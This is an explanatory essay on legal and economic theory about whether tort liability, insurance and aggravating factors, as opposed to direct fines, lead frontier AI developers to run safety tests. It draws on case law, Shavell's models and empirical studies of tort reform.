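# Do safety duties enforced only through liability or as aggravating factors change what developers do?

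## Direct and indirect ways of enforcing a safety duty

A safety duty is a legal obligation to take some precaution against harming other people, such as fencing a machine or testing a drug before selling it. If the duty is directly sanctioned, an authority can punish a company for breaching it, even if no harm follows and the company breaks no other rule. An indirectly enforced duty has no penalty of its own, so a company that ignores it faces consequences only through another event, such as a lawsuit after an accident, a dispute with an insurer, or a fine for a different offence. The question is whether indirect enforcement deters companies, meaning that the expected legal cost of ignoring the duty changes what they do.

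Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In a frontier AI safety commitment, a developer publicly promises to test its most capable models for severe risks and to apply stated safeguards. Because the developer writes the promise itself, breaking it carries no penalty of its own unless a legislature turns it into law. Legislators in California and New York have begun to write such laws, but *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) still calls advance regulation of these models anemic. The paper argues that until this changes, American developers answer mainly to tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation.

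### One duty under four regimes

Suppose a company has a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and skips the test. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a powerful general-purpose system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to write a computer worm that they could not have written without it, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage.

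If the law directly penalizes a failure to test, the regulator does not have to prove anything about the worm. It needs to establish only that the duty applied to this model and that the company released it untested. It could have fined the company on the day of release, and it could impose the same fine on a company whose untested model never hurt anyone. This approach is weakest at detecting violations. Skipping a test causes no visible damage by itself, so the regulator has to learn of it from an inspection, a mandatory report or an employee.

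Without such a fine, the worm's victims can still sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. (Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.) They can sue only after the harm occurs, and will do so only if the damage is traced to the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a person who never learns that a criminal used an AI system to steal their bank login. If victims do sue, the missing test becomes evidence of carelessness. The company may then owe compensation and, if it was reckless, punitive damages, an additional sum meant as punishment.

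An insurer enforces the duty by contract. In return for a premium, it agrees to cover damages that a court awards against the company. Before selling the policy, the insurer can ask whether the company tests its models, and charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't. A company may therefore pay for skipping the test long before a model causes harm. The policy can also exclude harm caused by untested models. None of these terms bind a company that goes without insurance. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk because someone else bears the cost.

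The missing test can also be an aggravating factor, which is a fact that raises the penalty for a separate breach. Suppose a regulator fines the company for concealing the worm incident. The regulator might increase that fine because the company had not run the test. If the company had reported the incident on time, it would have paid nothing for the missing test. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a similar rule in tort law, under which a developer that loses a suit would owe damages beyond compensation if it had not employed competent, independent outsiders to look for the relevant kind of risk. A developer that hires no evaluators and injures nobody would owe nothing under that rule.

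| Regime | What triggers enforcement | Who starts it | Is harm needed? | What the company stands to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for the omission | The missing test itself | A regulator or prosecutor | No | The fine, and possibly permission to sell |
| Negligence suit | An injury that a victim can trace to the company | The victim | Yes | Compensation, legal costs, reputation, sometimes punitive damages |
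| Insurer's terms | An application, a renewal or a claim | The insurer | No for the premium, yes for a refused claim | A higher premium, or cover when it needs it most |
| Higher penalty for another breach | Proof of the other breach | Whoever enforces the other rule | Only if the other rule requires it | The increase in that other penalty |

Direct and indirect enforcement can overlap. A company that breaks a directly sanctioned duty may be fined and later have the same breach used against it in a negligence suit. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this overlap most valuable where regulators struggle to detect violations, because the prospect of damages raises the expected cost of breaches that inspectors would miss.

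### What the victim has to prove

The elements of negligence are duty, breach, causation and harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, expresses these as three things the plaintiff must prove: that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The judge decides, as a question of law, whether the defendant owed a duty, and the jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it.

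The company in the worm case can contest every element. On duty, it will argue that a criminal did the damage, and the Judicial Council of California cites rulings that a defendant has no duty to guard against other people's conduct without a special relationship to one of them. Courts have made exceptions for defendants who themselves put the victim in danger. Much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that developers' own public warnings about misuse help the plaintiff on this point. They also expect states to differ, as states have over gun makers' liability for shootings.

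Breach means taking less care than a reasonably careful developer would have taken in the same circumstances. Causation is harder to prove, because the plaintiff has to link the injury to the careless part of the company's conduct, not just to the model. If the company skipped a test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger and that the company would then have held the model back or added a safeguard. A company could therefore admit to skipping the test and still win on causation. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, expects causation to be perhaps the hardest element for plaintiffs in AI cases, because outputs vary with the prompt, developers keep updating their models and several people may act between the output and the injury.

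Finally, the harm must be of a kind that the law compensates, such as property damage. Financial loss alone often does not qualify, and neither does diffuse injury to the public, such as election interference.

### How a written standard enters the case

Those four elements don't include a testing standard. A plaintiff who wants to rely on one has to introduce it, and its weight depends on who wrote it.

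A safety duty carries the most weight in a negligence suit when a statute sets it. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court treats the breach of a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care, so the plaintiff need not persuade the jury that a reasonable company would have run a test the statute requires. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025) sets four conditions: the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation; the violation caused the injury; the injury is of the type the lawmakers meant to prevent; and the victim belongs to the group they meant to protect. In California, meeting these conditions creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut with an excuse. The excuses listed in the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, include a reasonable attempt to comply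 and confusion in how the authorities presented the requirement.

A law that required the test could trigger this doctrine, but a voluntary commitment cannot, because it is not a statute. The effect of a law that only required developers to publish a testing policy is less clear, because a judge would have to decide whether legislators passed it to prevent computer worms or to inform the public.

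Industry custom is weaker, and it can help either side. A company looks careless if it skips a test that most developers run, but has a decent though incomplete defence if no developer runs it. The classic authority is *The Tj Hooper*, a shipping case. In March 1928 two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey, having missed the weather reports because the tugs' owner had not supplied radio receivers. Only one towing line did supply them, but Judge Hand (1932) held the tugs liable, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device. By the same logic, a plaintiff could argue that an AI developer should have run a particular test even if only one other developer runs it. Ramakrishnan suggests a statute that would go further, with extra damages or penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable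 developer used.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) relies on the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. Such standards are admissible as evidence, but their force is easy to overstate. Jurors may give them a lot of weight or very little, and hear about them only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

A company's own safety rules can also be evidence against it. The leading California case, *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), arose from a 1962 collision between a police car answering a bank robbery call and a motorist, who died. Several witnesses said the traffic light was red for the police car. Police training bulletins told officers to slow to about fifteen miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against the signal, but the trial judge kept the bulletins from the jury. Justice Tobriner ruled that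 the jury should have seen them. He reasoned that an employer's safety rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions are feasible without frustrating the enterprise. The employer can still explain that it wrote a rule out of excess caution. Two justices dissented, viewing the bulletins as only lectures for trainees.

New York's highest court set a different limit in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005). The plaintiffs relied on the opera house's guideline that staff should escort ticket holders by flashlight when the lights were low. The court held that the guideline went beyond ordinary care and so could not support liability. In *Pomahac v TrizecHahn 1065 Ave. of Ams., LLC*, a New York court restated the rule that breach of an internal policy may be some evidence of negligence, unless the policy requires more than reasonable care.

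The difference matters for frontier commitments, many of which aim to exceed ordinary practice. A California jury would probably hear about a broken promise to test, while a New York judge might exclude that evidence. The New York judge would first have to decide what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, which no court has settled. Both lines of cases concern instructions to staff, and courts may treat a public pledge differently. Och warns that plaintiffs can present aspirational public statements as a self-imposed duty, and advises companies to adopt realistic policies and be able to show that they follow them. The same warning could lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company to promise less.

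Testing can decide a case even when no statute or other written standard requires it. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly before release. In Ramakrishnan's account, both sides treat testing as a measure of reasonable care.

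### Safe harbours

Breaking a standard usually hurts a company's case more than following one helps it. Under model jury instructions from New Jersey Courts and the New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards is evidence of care but is not conclusive. A legislature can change this with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it followed a stated standard.

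A safe harbour works like an aggravating factor in reverse. Suppose the fine for some other breach rises from $10 million to $14 million if the company also skipped the test. The incentive is the same if the fine starts at $14 million and falls to $10 million if the company ran the test. In both cases, skipping the test adds $4 million to the fine if the authority proves the other breach. If there is a one in twenty chance of the authority proving it, the expected cost of skipping the test is $200,000, and a company that considers only this expected cost will not run a test that costs more.

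The two devices still differ in practice. Aggravation makes the underlying business more expensive for careless companies, while a safe harbour makes it cheaper for careful ones and so may encourage more of it. A regulator seeking a larger fine usually has to prove that the company failed in its duty, whereas a company claiming a safe harbour usually has to prove that it met the standard, which gives it a strong reason to keep records. If the protection is complete, the company also loses its legal incentive to exceed the standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may let regulatory compliance block tort claims, but urge caution.

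### What a change in behaviour can look like

Each of these regimes is meant to make the developer take more care, by running the test, fixing the problems it finds and delaying release if necessary. The developer may instead reduce its activity, by releasing fewer models or switching off a risky feature. It may withdraw from a market and leave the customers there to a competitor. It may add policies and sign-off forms without changing its engineering. Or it may change nothing, perhaps because the expected penalty is small, or because it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay all the damages it might owe and so is not deterred by the part it cannot pay.

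Care and activity are not always easy to separate. In driving, for example, care is how attentively someone drives and activity is how many miles they cover. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law reaches only the care with which developers build models, not the decision to build something dangerous. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk is itself a failure of care, and that courts have long been able to treat it as one. Researchers who measure care take a side in this argument, even if unintentionally, when they include or exclude such decisions.

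Liability can also discourage a company from looking for dangers in its products. If a developer tests a model and finds a danger, a plaintiff can later use the record to show that the developer knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this pressure is probably stronger in AI than in cars or chemicals, where regulators can compel manufacturers to investigate and disclose. The same pressure can distort how a developer releases a model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run the model on their own machines, victims will struggle to prove which model an attacker used, whereas access through the developer's own servers leaves logs. Publishing the weights is therefore both riskier and harder to trace, although under a negligence rule a jury can hold that choice against the company.

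Because developers can respond to a law in so many ways, studies of the same law can report opposite results and all be correct. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, two of which cause serious incidents, and a new liability rule halves the number of releases without changing testing. A researcher who counts incidents will see them fall by half, one who counts tests per model will find no effect, and an economist who tracks new products will report serious harm to innovation. If the rule had led companies to test more, the number of known hazards might have risen, because testing finds hazards that already existed. Published policies are the easiest thing to count, but they can multiply without any change in what engineers do. Where most companies already ran the test before the rule took effect, even a severe penalty may not show up in the data, because its only effect is to stop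 them from dropping the test later.

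## What economic theory predicts for each kind of enforcement

In the basic economic model of accident law, a company takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than the expected legal bill for leaving it out. The expected bill is the possible payment multiplied by its probability.

The expected cost of skipping a precaution depends on how the law enforces it:

- Direct fine: the chance that the authority detects the omission × the fine.
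- Liability: the chance of harm × the chance of a successful claim × the damages or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.
- Aggravating factor: the chance that the authority punishes another breach × the increase in that penalty.

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, used the liability formula to compare lawsuits with safety rules. Under negligence, a company expects to pay the amount given by the formula only if it skips the precaution. Under strict liability, it pays for harm whether or not it took the precaution, so the precaution saves it money only by making harm less likely.

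### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer can run a yearly safety test for $10 million. The test lowers the chance that its model causes $4 billion of harm that year from 1% to 0.5%. It therefore prevents $20 million of expected harm, twice what it costs.

| Enforcement | Calculation | Expected cost of skipping the test | Does the company test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
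| $50m fine, 30% chance of detection | 30% × $50m | $15m | Yes |
| Negligence, 40% chance of a successful claim | 1% × 40% × $4bn | $16m | Yes |
| Negligence, but the company has only $1.5bn | 1% × 40% × $1.5bn | $6m | No |
| Negligence, but the company pays only for harm the test would have prevented | 0.5% × 40% × $4bn | $8m | No |
| 25% increase in a $50m fine for another breach, 10% chance of that fine | 10% × $12.5m | $1.25m | No |

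The results depend on the numbers assumed. If the authority detects only one omission in ten, the expected fine is $5 million and the company skips the test, while an ordinary negligence rule still makes it test. The fine makes the company test only if the chance of detection is at least 20%, and the negligence rule does so only if the company's assets are at least $2.5 billion. If the company pays only for preventable harm, it skips the test under the negligence rule whenever fewer than half of claims succeed.

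Even the aggravating factor can create the largest expected cost. Suppose the other breach carries a fine of $2 billion, as it might if the fine depends on worldwide revenue. A 25% increase is then $500 million, and a 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $50 million, more than three times that of the direct fine. Aggravation is weak in the table because the underlying fine is small and unlikely, which a legislature can change. But however large the fine, a company can still avoid the increase by obeying the other rule. If better compliance with that rule cuts the chance of a fine from 10% to 1%, the expected increase falls to $5 million and the company can drop the test.

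### When liability works better than regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies know more about the risk than the regulator does, whether companies can pay for the harm they do, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

The main argument for liability is that it can work without the government knowing anything about a developer's model in advance. Suppose a second developer has a narrower model that could cause only $400 million of harm. The same test would still cost $10 million but would prevent only $2 million of expected harm, so this developer should not run it. A regulator that cannot tell the two developers apart will fine either one for skipping the test, so the second will waste money on running it. Under negligence, the second developer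 expects to pay at most $1.6 million for skipping the test, so it will skip it.

Shavell's formal model has the same structure. Each party knows how much harm its own accident would do, between $10,000 and $100,000, while the regulator knows only the range and must set one standard for everyone. The best single standard makes every party spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for those whose accidents would do less than $55,000 in harm and too little for those whose accidents would do more. Liability gives a better overall result than this standard if parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, and it still does with $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance, the single standard is better.

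Liability is also cheap to run, because courts act only after an accident. If 100 developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing harm, a regulator must check 100 companies a year, while courts will hear roughly one case. Shavell (2012) argued that this saving lets courts examine each defendant's conduct in more detail than a regulator can.

Shavell thought that existing law roughly followed these considerations. If a tree's owner cuts it down and it hits a neighbour's garage, the owner knows the tree better than any official could, is easy to identify and can afford to pay for the damage. Nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects, by contrast, can cause losses greater than a company's assets. Victims may not learn for years what made them ill, and a public agency may be better placed to assemble the expertise needed to judge the risk.

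Frontier AI has features of both groups. Like a reactor, a model could cause more harm than its developer can pay for, and victims may struggle to trace the harm to it. But the developer usually knows much more about the model than any regulator does, which is the strongest reason for relying on liability.

Shavell's comparison favors regulation in one respect, because his model assumes perfect enforcement, so nobody can operate without meeting the standard. Imperfect enforcement can easily change which tool works better, as the drop in detection from 30% to 10% did in the example, although Shavell wrote that it would not change the analysis in an essential way.

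### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on its safety.

Liability can also fail to deter large companies if the potential harm far exceeds their assets. Suppose the accident in the invented example is a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse, with a 0.01% chance of causing $400 billion in harm. Expected harm is still $40 million a year, and a test that halves the risk is still worth $20 million. But for a company with $4 billion, the expected cost of skipping the test under negligence falls from $16 million to $160,000. Frontier AI safety commitments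 mostly address rare, severe risks like this.

A direct fine largely avoids this problem. A company with $1.5 billion can pay a $50 million fine even though it could not pay for a $4 billion accident. The fine can be that small because the authority can impose it every time it finds a missing test, even if no accident has happened.

Shavell found that when a company's assets are limited, negligence gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose the company has $1.5 billion, the test costs $10 million, and every victim sues and wins whenever the law allows it. Under negligence, the company expects to pay $15 million in damages if it skips the test and nothing if it runs it, so it tests. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $15 million without the test and $7.5 million with it. It doesn't test, because the $7.5 million saving is less than the cost of the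 test.

This ranking depends on the assumption that care requires effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money, as safety tests do. Shavell noticed that money spent on care is no longer available to pay victims, but considered the effect unimportant. He is probably right about rare accidents, since the effect matters only in the few cases where an accident bankrupts the company.

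The possible remedies all have drawbacks. A legislature could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but this can exclude owners who would willingly pay for the damage they are expected to cause. For example, if a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage but its expected damage is only about $100,000, a $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could and would pay the $100,000. Courts could make parent companies pay, but this helps only if the parent has money and can control what the subsidiary does. Prosecutors could threaten managers with prison, at considerable cost to society. Compulsory insurance can also help, but Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it weakens the incentive to be careful if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is.

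Regulation and negligence leave a different gap. Under either system, a developer that runs the test pays for none of the $20 million in harm it is still expected to cause other people each year. If the model earns the developer $15 million a year after the cost of testing, the developer will release it even though the expected harm is greater than the profit. Strict liability with reliable lawsuits would stop the release, but that would be a mistake if users gained another $30 million from the model beyond what they paid for it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of such benefits to others.

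### Vague standards

In the example so far, everyone knows which test a careful developer would run. Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied what happens when companies have to guess how much care a court will demand. They published the argument in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and a mathematical version in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

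They found that vagueness can lead to too little care or too much. A careless company may escape liability, which weakens its incentive to be careful. But extra care also lowers the chance of being found liable, and a company that isn't found liable avoids the whole award, including damages for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

In their model, x is the riskiness of the company's conduct, L(x) is the expected harm and F(x) is the chance that a court finds the conduct too risky. Starting from the level of risk that is best for society, a small increase in risk changes the company's expected profit by

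(1 − F)L′ − F′L

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The expression (1 − F)L′ is the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for, and F′L is the cost of the greater chance of having to pay for everything. If the total is positive, the company takes too little care. If it is negative, it takes too much.

Both results can occur in the invented example. Suppose jurors disagree about what care requires, so that 20% of claims succeed even against a company that ran the test. The test then cuts the expected bill from $16 million to $4 million, and that saving still exceeds the test's cost. The company may also pay $2 million for an outside audit that prevents no harm but impresses jurors, so that only 5% of claims succeed and the expected bill falls by another $3 million. Now suppose jurors cannot tell careful developers from careless ones,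 and 40% of claims succeed whether or not the company runs the test. The test then saves only $8 million, which is less than it costs, so the company drops it.

Warren Schwartz concluded in *Legal Error* (1998) that too much care is more likely than too little unless judges and juries differ greatly in their views. They may well do so when a technology is new. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987), used genetic engineering as their example of high uncertainty because nobody yet knew how much testing was appropriate. Frontier AI is in a similar position today, so theory gives more reason to worry about too little care in AI than in an established field such as driving.

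The danger of too much care also depends on how courts treat causation. Grady and Kahan assume that a careless defendant pays only for harm that the required care would have prevented. Under this rule, legal errors can cause too little care but never too much. Schwartz illustrates this with a cricket ground where the best fence height is ten feet but courts mistakenly require eleven. An owner who builds a ten-foot fence is liable only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet. Paying for those injuries costs less than adding the extra foot, so the owner still builds the ten-foot fence.

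Schwartz found this persuasive where a court can separate preventable from unpreventable harm, as it can with the height of a ball. He suspected that where the two are hard to tell apart, courts often ignore the question and make the careless defendant pay for everything. They will often be hard to tell apart in AI accidents. A court could instead require plaintiffs to show that the missing test would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If the only evidence is the share of dangers the test catches, a developer that skips a test able to catch 40% of them would never pay, while one that skips a test able to catch 60% would pay every time.

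A directly sanctioned duty can be just as vague. Calfee and Craswell had in mind regulatory fields such as antitrust and securities fraud, as well as negligence. Fining developers for lacking "reasonable safeguards" would raise the same problem, but fining them for not running a specified test would mostly avoid it.

### Scaling up damages

If companies often escape paying for the harm they cause, courts could award higher damages against those they hold liable. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. The standard formula sets total damages at the harm divided by the chance of liability. If that chance is 40%, a developer held liable for a $4 billion accident would owe $10 billion, or 2.5 times the harm.

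This gives the developer exactly the right incentive if it pays only for preventable harm. The expected cost of skipping the test is then 0.5% × 40% × $10 billion, or $20 million, which equals the expected harm that the test prevents. If the developer pays for all harm after a careless omission, the expected cost is $40 million, and it would be willing to pay up to twice what the test is worth. In that case, a multiplier of 1.25 would be enough. Calfee and Craswell proved more generally that with a vague standard and liability for all harm, the right multiplier is smaller than the usual formula implies and may be below one.

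The same reasoning applies to fines and aggravating factors. For the company's expected cost to be $20 million, a fine would have to be about $67 million if the violation had a 30% chance of being detected. If the violation instead increased another penalty that the company had a 10% chance of paying, the increase would have to be $200 million.

Once damages exceed what a company can pay, raising them does not increase its loss. A developer with $1.5 billion loses the same amount whether the court awards $4 billion or $10 billion. American constitutional law is also an obstacle to using larger damages as a deterrent. According to Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, the US Supreme Court has all but rejected deterrence as a reason for punitive damages and puts more weight on retribution, although states keep some freedom to pursue deterrence.

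### Using regulation and liability together

Because direct fines and lawsuits fail for different reasons, a legislature may do better with both. Suppose the authority detects only 10% of missing tests and the developer has only $1.5 billion. Skipping a $10 million test then costs the developer an expected $5 million under the fine and $6 million under negligence. Neither alone is enough to make it test, but the combined $11 million is.

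In Shavell's model, the regulator sets a minimum level of care, and liability leads companies that pose greater risks to take more care than that. The regulator can therefore require less than it would without liability. In his numerical example, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70 when liability is strong, and to $76 when it is somewhat weaker. At the weakest level of liability he considered, the standard stays at $86.12 and lawsuits add nothing. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) also favours a lower standard, but for a different reason. In its model, companies can pay damages and victims do sue, and the regulator's minimum corrects errors caused by uncertainty about what courts will demand.

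A safe harbour that protects developers completely from liability removes the pressure to exceed its standard, so the standard has to require the full amount of care. A minimum written on the assumption that lawsuits will continue would be too low.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, disputed both models' case for combining liability with regulation. He objected that a regulator in the model of Kolstad and colleagues could achieve the best result alone, so the model gives no reason to keep liability. He argued that using both tools helps in Shavell's model because damages ignore the chance that a company escapes suit. If courts scaled damages up correctly and all companies were equally wealthy, adding a second tool would never help. Schmitz instead argued for combining them because companies differ in wealth. The minimum standard controls the ones that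 could not pay damages, while the threat of a lawsuit makes richer companies do more. That describes AI reasonably well, since both start-ups and some of the world's richest companies develop models.

Money also cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that, in such cases, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may include a safety standard too.

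Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes about which companies should take precautions. They find that letting regulation block lawsuits may be efficient if the activity's benefits to society exceed the expected harm from companies that take too few precautions. Developers could use this result to argue for a safe harbour, but they would need to show that the condition holds even for the most severe risks.

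### Assumptions about how companies decide

All of these calculations assume that managers know the odds. In the example, a manager who believes that the chance of an accident is 0.6%, when it is really 1%, will skip the test under negligence. The effect of the direct fine depends instead on managers' estimate of the chance of detection, which they can learn from experience much sooner than the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

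Shavell extended his model to cover this problem by assuming the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't. When the danger was greater than companies believed, the best minimum standard alongside liability rose from $70 to $81. When it was smaller, the best minimum was zero, because companies were already taking more care than they needed to.

Developers may know more than regulators about frontier models, but fear of lawsuits can discourage them from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own perverse in this respect, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. This weakens the best argument for liability, which is that it uses what developers already know. A duty to run a specified test and report the result would produce some of the missing information.

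The formulas also treat a company as one person who both decides and pays. But the head of a product team may decide whether to test, and may leave before any court rules. Over three years, the chance of an accident without the test is about 3%, while an authority with 30% yearly detection has about a 66% chance of catching at least one missing test. A manager who thinks three years ahead will therefore worry much more about the fine than about liability, even though their expected costs to the company are almost the same. The board can tie the manager's pay to testing, but it cannot make an employee pay a $4 billion judgment.

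Delayed payment weakens liability further. If the court orders payment five years after the accident without adding interest, and the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, the $16 million expected cost is equivalent to $9.9 million today, slightly less than the cost of the test.

Other pressures can also make the developer more careful. If customers would take $4 million of business elsewhere after learning that it skipped the test, testing costs it only $6 million on balance. Negligence liability is then enough to make the developer test, even if it pays only for preventable harm, but the $1.25 million aggravating factor is still too small.

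Gary Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, reviewed objections of this kind from critics who doubted that lawsuits deter anyone. People may not know the law, may ignore a small chance of a large loss, or may cause accidents through momentary inattention that no penalty can prevent. Schwartz thought each objection had force in some settings and little in others. Large institutions, for example, should be reasonably good at finding out what they might owe, and leaving a fence off a swimming pool is a deliberate choice. Releasing a model without a planned test is usually deliberate too. He concluded that liability deters to a significant extent, but less thoroughly than the models predict. He also advised economists to spend less time fine-tuning liability rules. If he is right, the gap between $15 million and $16 million in the table should not affect anyone's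 choice of rule, but the gap between $16 million and $1.25 million probably should.

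## Experiments and law reforms that changed tort liability

Researchers have used two main methods to test whether liability deters. Some give volunteers the same decision under different legal rules. This isolates the effect of the rule, but the stakes are small and the situation is invented. Others look for changes in injuries, deaths or new products after a legislature or court changes the law. These reforms affect real doctors, drivers and manufacturers, whose conduct also changes for many other reasons.

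### Experiments with volunteers

Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, compared the threat of a fine with the threat of a lawsuit. They gave more than 700 first-year law students scenarios and asked how likely they would be to do something risky, such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets. One group read that the act had no legal consequences. A second read that they might face a significant criminal fine. A third read that no law or rule forbade the act, but that they might be sued and have to pay for any injury. A fourth read nothing about the law. The threat of a fine made students much less willing to take the risk, but the threat of a lawsuit made no significant difference.

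The survey's wording may explain part of this result. John Goldberg (2013), reviewing the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that students could have read the lawsuit version as permission to take the risk if they were willing to pay for the damage. Real negligence law treats carelessness as a wrong. The survey also gave no probabilities or amounts, so a "significant" fine may have sounded worse than a possible lawsuit. The students were predicting their own behaviour as individuals, and most had not finished their first course on tort law. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that merely having to pay for harm deters little than that negligence law deters little.

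People respond to damages when they have money at stake, if the damages are large or likely enough. In *Assuring Civil Damages Adequately Deter*, Eisenberg and Engel (2014) used a public good game, in which each player repeatedly decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. Players are tempted to keep their money and benefit from other people's contributions, and cooperation tends to decay. In this version, a random draw in each round decided whether one player could claim damages from another.

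When the claimant could recover only their own loss, as in an ordinary lawsuit, contributions still fell, but more slowly. When the claimant could recover the whole group's loss, as in a class action, contributions held steady, but only if the chance of having to pay was high enough. Contributions also held steady under treble damages. The results for individual and group damages both held when the claimant could have the money destroyed instead of keeping it, which is closer to reporting someone to an authority. Eisenberg and Engel had set the payoffs so that a player interested only in money would never contribute, so damages must have worked partly through something other than the financial incentive. They caution that the game cannot reproduce decisions about real precautions.

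Their next experiment, described in Mark Geistfeld's 2016 review for Jotwell, tried to separate these routes. One player chose how much of a profitable but risky activity to undertake, and another player could lose money as a result. At first, 86% of the players making this choice maximized their own profit. After the experimenters announced a lower amount as socially desirable, with no penalty for exceeding it, the share fell to 65%. It fell to 58% when players who exceeded that amount and caused a loss had a 50% chance of being publicly blamed, and to 33% when those players also had to compensate the victim.

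Damages accounted for 25 points of the 53-point fall, and the announcement alone for 21. The 21-point fall is relevant to safety commitments, which also carry no penalty. But the announcement coincided with a switch from a single decision to fifty repeated ones, which may explain some of the change. Geistfeld worried that the complicated profit formula may have led players to treat the task as an investment puzzle until the announcement reminded them that someone could get hurt. If so, an announcement would have less effect on people who already know they are making a safety decision.

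Liability may also deter less when several people contribute to one injury. In laboratory experiments by Dillbary and Metcalf, participants reasoned that they were responsible only if the harm would not have happened without them, and so they committed the act that group liability was supposed to discourage. A developer could reason the same way about a dangerous capability that it expects competitors to release anyway.

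### Damage caps and immunity in medicine

Much of the evidence from real lawsuits comes from medicine. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, write that American doctors had trouble finding affordable liability insurance in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. Each time, medical societies pressed states to make suits harder to bring or to reduce the awards. Many states capped noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for pain and suffering rather than for medical bills and lost wages. If the threat of liability makes doctors more careful, patients should fare worse after a cap.

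Most studies have not found that liability changes behavior. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of the relationship between malpractice risk and quality of care.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability risk | Some evidence of an association |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
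| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, did not go with better care.

A newer review agrees about patients' outcomes but finds that doctors changed what they did. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) collects more than 100 pieces of evidence and gives more weight to studies that follow states over time as their laws change. Caps on noneconomic damages tended to reduce lawsuits, the quantity of most services and total spending, and to increase the number of doctors. Patients' outcomes did not get worse. Courtemanche and Garuccio infer that doctors had been practising defensive medicine, ordering care to avoid lawsuits rather than because patients needed it. The Kentucky Hospital Association,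 whose members are potential defendants in malpractice suits, funded the work.

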